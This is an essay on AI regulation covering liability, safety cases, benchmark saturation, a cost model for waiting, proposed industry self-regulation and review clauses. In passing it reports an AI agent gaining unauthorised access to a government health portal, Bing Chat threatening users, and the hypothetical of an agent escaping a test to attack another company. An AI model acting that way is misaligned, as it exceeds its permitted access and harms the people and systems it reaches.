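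Liability can raise the question of standards too. If victims have to prove negligence, a court must decide what a careful developer would have done, which depends on the knowledge and practice of the time. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so a court doesn't have to judge its precautions. The victim must still prove that the model caused the harm, which could be hard if, for example, hackers also used other software and could have succeeded without the model.

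Liability usefully adds to the other duties for smaller harms because it compensates victims, while a fine goes to the state. The largest harms also require duties that apply before anything goes wrong.

### What it takes to prove a breach

Suppose criminals use our provider's model to shut down a hospital's computers. The table shows what somebody would have to prove under each kind of duty.

| Duty | What somebody has to prove | The provider's best defence |
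|---|---|---|
| Process duty | The authority must prove that the provider skipped a required step or did it inadequately | Its records are complete, however dangerous the model was |
| Safety case kept on file | The authority must prove that the case is missing or does not support its claim | Competent reviewers could disagree about whether it does |
| Safety case approved before release | The authority must prove that the provider had no approval, misled the reviewers, or carried on after the case became invalid | The release was within the approved case, and nothing had invalidated it |
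| Liability for negligence | The hospital must prove its loss, that the model caused it, and that the provider was careless | The attack had other causes, or a careful developer would have done the same |
| Strict liability | The hospital must prove its loss and that the model caused it | The attack had other causes |

An approved safety case can make the authority's job easier. Suppose our provider tested its model on the university's new networks in May, saw it break into 15 of 50, and kept offering it. The authority would need only the test log, the approved case and the date of the attack. It wouldn't have to prove that 15 break-ins are too many, because the provider had already named 13 as the number that would invalidate its case. A provider that wanted to avoid this would write vaguer conditions, so reviewers would have to refuse any case whose conditions nobody could check.

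## When to fix a standard and who may revise it

A precise condition is easier to enforce than a vague one, but it goes out of date sooner. Legislators therefore have to decide how early to write down the details of a duty and who may change them.

### Drafting time and the life of a test

The European Commission first requested standards for high-risk AI in 2023 and cited the first one in October 2026, more than three years later. Some AI tests become obsolete much faster. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, appeared in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of them. Fourteen months later GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6%, and Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the test, declared it saturated, meaning it no longer separates the strongest models. On ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games, the best score with the standard scaffold rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to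 62.7% in early September.

A test required by a standard is useful in law only from the date the standard takes effect until the test stops being informative. FrontierMath Tier 4 stayed informative for about 14 months after it appeared. EN 18286, the standard on quality management, took about 11.5 months from public enquiry to citation. If a committee had picked Tier 4 on the day it appeared and moved at that speed, the test would have been useful for two and a half months. With a three-year procedure, it would have been saturated for almost two years before the standard took effect. The standard might also have required a faulty version, because in June 2026 Epoch had to correct errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

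A legal limit can remain clear after the test it relies on is saturated. If a law prohibited the release of any model that scores above 50% on a hacking test, and every new model scored 98%, each release would clearly be illegal. But the limit would no longer distinguish an unusually dangerous model from an ordinary one, and legislators would have to decide whether they had meant to stop every release.

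These two tests probably went out of date faster than most because developers compete on them. A test of whether hiring software ranks older applicants too low could stay useful for many years, because it doesn't get easier as the software becomes more capable.

The comparison shows even less about management standards. EN 18286 requires a company to have procedures for testing, and a duty to record who approved a release is as useful for GPT-6 Astra as for a much weaker model. Management standards become outdated when companies change how they work. For example, a procedure built around separate software updates is a poor fit for an agent with a growing memory. A committee that takes three years may therefore be fast enough to write procedures but far too slow to choose tests, which is a reason to put the tests in a separate document that is quicker to revise.

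### The cost of waiting and the cost of being wrong

Legislators who wait accept the harm that happens while no standard applies. If they act early, they are more likely to adopt a wrong standard, and it will do damage until somebody corrects it. Let h be the monthly harm that a good standard would prevent, and T the number of months they might wait. Let w be the monthly cost of a wrong standard, including the harm it fails to prevent, and R the number of months needed to correct it. The probability that the standard is wrong is p₀ if they act now and p₁ if they wait. The expected costs are

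acting now: p₀ × w × R

waiting: h × T + p₁ × w × R

so acting now is better if

(p₀ − p₁) × w × R < h × T.

In this invented example, h is €10 million and w is €20 million. Half of w is continuing harm, and the other half is money that companies waste on useless measures. Waiting 18 months would reduce the chance of a wrong standard from 50% to 20%, and correcting a wrong standard takes 12 months. The table shows this case and three variations.

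| Assumption | Cost of acting now | Cost of waiting | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | €120 million | €228 million | Acting now |
| A correction takes 36 months | €360 million | €324 million | Waiting |
| The harm is only €2 million a month, so w is €12 million | €72 million | €65 million | Waiting |
| Waiting teaches nobody anything, so p₁ is still 50% | €120 million | €300 million | Acting now |

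The result reverses when correction takes 30 months. Under these assumptions, the EU should act now if it could correct an AI standard in about a year, but it would do better to wait if correction took as long as producing the first standard did. The speed of revision may therefore matter more than the quality of the first edition.

The model is crude. It assumes that somebody notices the mistake and that the correction works. It also counts only one mistake, whereas a standard that names AI tests will go wrong again every year or two. And averages are a poor guide if one possible harm is an irreversible catastrophe. But the model is useful for comparing the main positions in the debate, which mostly differ over one or two of its quantities.

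### Waiting for evidence

In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill on the most advanced models. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes some of the objections to it. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties, and worried about unintended consequences for American competitiveness. Newsom wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

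In the model's terms, these critics thought that p₀ was high and that waiting would reduce it. When nobody has seen the harm, legislators have to guess which precautions would prevent it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton researchers whom the paper also quotes, argue that there is no past data for calibrating estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence. A wrong guess is expensive if companies spend years building their procedures around it.

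*The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* (Yoo, 2026) reports that Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, similarly argued that untested guardrails were "more likely to raise uncertainty than lower it". The Commission also wanted regulators to compare AI with what people would do without it. If a triage program misses 3% of emergencies and the nurses it assists miss 5% on their own, a rule that allows at most 1% could lead to more deaths by keeping the program out of hospitals.

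By December 2025 the Australian government had dropped its plan for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that on 10 November 2026 the government announced it would legislate mandatory protections that apply to companies developing the most advanced models. The same day, the government released the recommendations of its review into a June incident in which an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government portal for health statistics.

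This case partly supports both sides. Waiting seems to have led to a better-targeted rule, since the new plan covers a few developers instead of high-risk AI across the economy, and it is doubtful that the old guardrails would have stopped OpenAI's agent. But the government changed its mind because of an actual intrusion. Waiting for the first clear evidence is tolerable when that evidence is an incident on a statistics website, but would not be if it were an engineered disease.

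Governments may also wait for much longer than 18 months. The Los Angeles Times commentary *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) argues that regulation almost always arrives well after the damage. The US created its securities regulator in 1934, five years after the stock market crash. Federal oversight of the dust that causes black lung began in 1969, although the disease had been known since the mid-19th century. These examples show that evidence alone doesn't make a government act, though they are somewhat one-sided, because people remember the disasters that regulators failed to prevent and forget rules that came too early and achieved nothing.

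### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and his co-authors agree that policy needs evidence but don't expect enough of it to appear by itself. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Some harms are also hard to measure in a laboratory. And the absence of disasters so far proves little about the risk of rare ones. The space shuttle Challenger flew safely nine times before it exploded in 1986, a record compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 28%.

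If this is right, p₁ stays close to p₀ and waiting achieves little. Casper and colleagues therefore propose starting with process duties that produce information, much as food law can require nutrition facts on a label without banning any ingredients. They list 15 goals for rules that would help people identify and study AI risks.

They also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation. That is a good reason to check who is asking for more evidence, but it doesn't show that the request is wrong. The members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 might have had a point, regardless of what the tobacco industry did in 1965.

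The two camps disagree less than they seem to. One article that Casper and colleagues criticise calls for strong evidence before "highly committal" policy. A duty to report incidents commits a government to very little, much less than a cap on training or a ban on release would. People can therefore support reporting duties now and still disagree about whether there is enough evidence for caps or bans.

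In October 2026, four hundred scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for a single body that would both register and publish serious incidents and set containment standards for the whole industry (Infostart, *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra*, 2026). They want developers to isolate new models from outside networks at first, under independent supervision. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign because he thinks the recent incidents mostly reflect engineering errors rather than an existential risk. Even if he is right, a standard for isolating test systems would address those errors too. The register could also help settle the disagreement by showing outsiders how many of the incidents had ordinary causes.

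### Publishing early and revising often

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, writes in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) that research could easily take decades to produce the kind of risk management that nuclear power has. Nuclear regulators assess a limited set of accidents, while AI could cause harm in many poorly understood ways, and nobody can study dangerous models that don't exist yet. To him, it seems unwise to wait that long before regulating and unrealistic to stop AI development for that long.

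Karnofsky suggests that companies develop safety commitments the way they develop software, by publishing a rough version, finding its flaws, and improving it. Google DeepMind, for example, called its first safety framework exploratory. He asks critics to pay less attention to how rigorous each version is and more to how often companies revise their commitments and whether they list and resolve the open questions.

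This accepts a high p₀ in exchange for a small R. In the example above, if a correction took three months instead of twelve, acting now would cost €30 million and waiting would cost €192 million, so early release would be attractive.

AI safety standards will probably improve more slowly than software does, for two reasons. First, users report a broken button within hours, but a safety rule meant to prevent a rare disaster can be wrong for years without anybody noticing. Near misses, which were common in the industry in 2026, can reveal the mistake sooner, but only if companies report them. Second, a binding standard is harder to change than a voluntary one, because everyone who follows it needs time to adapt. If a regulator revised a testing standard every quarter and companies needed six months to change their procedures, they would never catch up.

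Revision can also weaken a standard, as companies' changes to their own frameworks have shown. This weakening would not show up under Karnofsky's criteria, because a company that loosens its framework every six months is still revising it often. Critics also need to ask how each revision changes the level of protection.

### Letting each sector decide

Yoo, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, prefers many standards to one. He argues that they should generally come from flexible processes involving many kinds of organisations, and that they will probably differ between industries. A typical AI product involves several companies, such as a data supplier, the developer of a general model, a firm that fine-tunes it, and the business that uses it. Standards can clarify what each is responsible for. Yoo wants standards to cover performance, data disclosure, validation methods, protection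 against attacks, and acceptable risk.

In the model, this makes mistakes less harmful. A wrong threshold in a standard for medical imaging doesn't affect banks, and radiologists will probably notice it sooner than a general committee would. They also know how often doctors miss tumours, so they can compare the software with a realistic alternative.

Sector standards work less well for risks that belong to no sector, such as an agent that escapes from a test and attacks another company. Faults in a general model can also affect every sector at once. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on AI insurance, estimate that over 80% of deployments depend on three providers. If ten sectors each test their own applications of the same model, all ten may miss the same hidden fault. Sector standards therefore need a common standard for the underlying models,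 but nobody has managed to write one.

Broad participation isn't quick either, as the delays in the European committee on AI standards show. Smaller committees for each sector might be faster, but they would probably all need the same few experts.

### Legislatures, agencies and committees

Legislatures are sometimes faster than standards bodies. The EU amended the AI Act in about eight months, less time than EN 18286 took to get from enquiry to citation. But the most urgent part of that amendment was changing some dates, which is much easier than choosing a cyber test.

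Leaving the details for later also makes a bill harder to judge. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act defined its main terms broadly and left a government department to supply the details afterwards. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (June 2026) describes how industry, labour organisations and academics complained that they couldn't judge the bill because the rules did not exist yet. The bill died in 2025. A legislature that wants an agency to revise the details may first have to publish a draft of them, so that people know what they are supporting.

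Agencies can hire specialists and change a rule without a new law, but they might not use that power. American law prohibits hiring practices that produce unjustified disparities between groups. In 1978, federal agencies explained how employers should measure these disparities, with paper-and-pencil tests in mind. According to Just Security, neither Congress nor the responsible agency has written an equivalent for machine-learning tools. Employers have had to work out for themselves how to assess those tools.

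| Who revises | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Voters can remove its members | It has little technical knowledge and many other things to do |
| Agency | It can employ experts and act without a new law | It may leave an outdated rule alone for decades |
| Standards committee | It brings together many kinds of expertise | Organisations that can afford to attend have the most influence |
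| Industry body | Its members know the models and can act quickly | Its members write rules for themselves and their competitors |

Australia plans to combine the first two. Parliament would set the duties, a new regulator would enforce them, and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise as global standards evolve. Developers would have to "respond to updated standards and rules as technologies change". Making this part of the duty seems sensible, but "respond" could mean anything from reading a new standard to complying with it within a month. The government has not published a draft law, a starting date or the thresholds for who is covered. Parliament will also have to decide whose updates developers must respond to. If a committee abroad can change what Australian law requires, critics will raise the usual objection to dynamic references, that a private body is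 making law.

### The body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning

The idea of an industry body came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that he wanted a US-led organisation to vet the most advanced models before release and slow the industry down if necessary. His model was FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working on such a body with Anthropic and Google (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026).

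The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies would go ahead with the group without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. There was no confirmed launch by early December 2026.

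The powers of the proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) are also unsettled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, but that nobody has set out how it would enforce them. The fullest account is 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese financial news site's summary of The Information's report. 李 writes that SAFA would also spell out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises. Its planners have not decided whether it should test models itself or how it would divide the work with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already does some testing. Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the first round of assessments.

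SAFA is therefore much weaker on paper than what Hassabis proposed, and weaker than FINRA. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency approves FINRA's rules. A developer that disliked SAFA's standards could apparently choose not to join. The companies had initially wanted federal oversight. According to 李, a draft White House order stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed new regulation, and the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

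SAFA is separate from the White House accord, whose signatories are due to hire external auditors by the end of 2026. If SAFA starts in 2027 and then certifies auditors, those companies will already have chosen theirs.

### Speed against capture

The case for such a body is that its members understand the models and could change a test within weeks of its becoming obsolete. The American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations without needing legislation in December 1979, about nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* argues that AI companies have a similar motive, because one company's disaster could ruin the whole industry's reputation. But the nuclear institute worked alongside a government regulator that could close a plant, and SAFA would have no such regulator to back it.

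Voluntary standards can have some legal force. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* praises the White House accord for its flexibility and notes that the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish companies that break public promises. The same reasoning could apply to a company that advertised its compliance with SAFA's standards and then ignored them, but not to one that resigned from SAFA first, because it would not have broken a promise.

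Critics of self-regulation worry about regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules for their own benefit. Just Security argues that this is already happening by default. When a law requires "accuracy" and no standard defines it, each provider writes its own definition, and courts may later adopt that definition because they have nothing else. The article's test of a rule is whether a regulator can use it to judge a provider against something other than the provider's own choices.

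A SAFA standard would partly pass. If SAFA set a limit of ten break-ins on fifty specified networks, a regulator could compare each member with that limit instead of with the member's own framework, which would be an improvement. But the members would still choose the limit together, so it would help little if they all preferred a lenient one.

The people a system harms have no say in these decisions. The article's example is the Dutch tax authority, which used an algorithm to look for benefit fraud and wrongly accused about 26,000 families. No published standard set an acceptable error rate, so nothing forced the authority to stop before the damage grew. A standard written by the authority and its suppliers might have set a rate, but the families would have wanted a lower one.

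Capture can also make rules too strict. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. If SAFA's tests cost €5 million a year, a company with revenue of €20 billion would spend 0.025% of its revenue on them, and one with revenue of €50 million would spend 10%. When Anthropic's chief executive asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that developers could coordinate on safety, Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, similarly warned that this could look like "moat digging" (Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026)).

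Both complaints can be true, because a standard that requires what its authors already do could be easy for them and expensive for everyone else. The remedy for both is to separate drafting from approval. An industry body could propose each change, publish its reasons, and let an agency object within, say, 30 days. This review should cover every change, not only those that relax the standard, because others may be meant to exclude rivals.

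Insurers could also set standards, and they have a better incentive because they pay when something goes wrong. Trout and colleagues, some of whom work for insurers, cite Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. An insurer loses money on claims if it accepts a lax test, and loses customers if it demands useless precautions. This incentive should work well for common, moderate losses. But Trout and colleagues expect catastrophes to need special arrangements such as government backstops, which would give insurers less reason to get those standards right.

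### Zero drafts, review clauses and expiry dates

Whoever revises a standard can save time by starting from a good draft. In 2025 NIST began a pilot project to write "zero drafts", which are preliminary standards based on suggestions from anyone who wants to contribute. NIST passes each draft to a standards body, which can rewrite or reject it. Early topics include documentation of models and datasets, and testing methods.

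A zero draft can shorten only the preparation stage, but that is the slowest part of the work. EN 18286 spent more than two years in preparation before its draft went to public enquiry. A zero draft also lets a small organisation contribute once in writing instead of sending somebody to meetings for years. But the first text tends to frame everything that follows. If NIST's draft treats cyber risk as a matter of break-ins, the committee may never seriously discuss stolen data.

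Legislators can also set a date for revising a rule. Under a review clause, somebody must reconsider the rule by that date, but it stays in force if they do nothing. Under an expiry clause, or sunset clause, the rule lapses unless somebody renews it. Busy legislators and officials often miss deadlines, so the choice depends mainly on whether it would be worse to keep an outdated rule or to lose one that is still needed.

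An outdated rule can be worse than none if it blocks useful products or gives a false sense of safety. But a rule can also lapse for reasons unrelated to its quality. An American law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats expired at the end of September 2025 because Congress could not agree on a budget. Congress did not revive it until November. A safety duty for AI developers could easily lapse in the same way, and some companies would have an interest in delaying its renewal.

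A better use of expiry dates is to let the test lapse but keep the duty. Suppose a law requires our provider to keep cyber risk acceptable, and an annex names fifty simulated networks as the test. The annex could expire after 12 months unless an agency renews it. If the agency did nothing, the provider would still have to keep the risk acceptable and use state-of-the-art methods to show that it had. The public would still be protected, though the provider would be somewhat less certain how to comply, and both would have a reason to press the agency for a new test.

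Fixed review dates suit AI tests badly, though. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, but models saturated FrontierMath Tier 4 in 14 months. Even with yearly reviews, if a law had adopted the test in July 2025, the first review would have come in July 2026, two months before saturation, and the next one ten months after it. Legislators could instead tie the review to an event, such as any model scoring over 90%, an audit that finds faults in more than a tenth of the tasks, or a serious incident that the test failed to predict.

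If a test is retired once a model scores 95%, a developer that dislikes the test could get rid of it by training a model on the answers. The law should therefore keep the old test in force until the agency names a new one, and set a deadline for the agency to do so. This leaves an obsolete test in place for a few months, but the agency can require developers to run other tests alongside it during that time.
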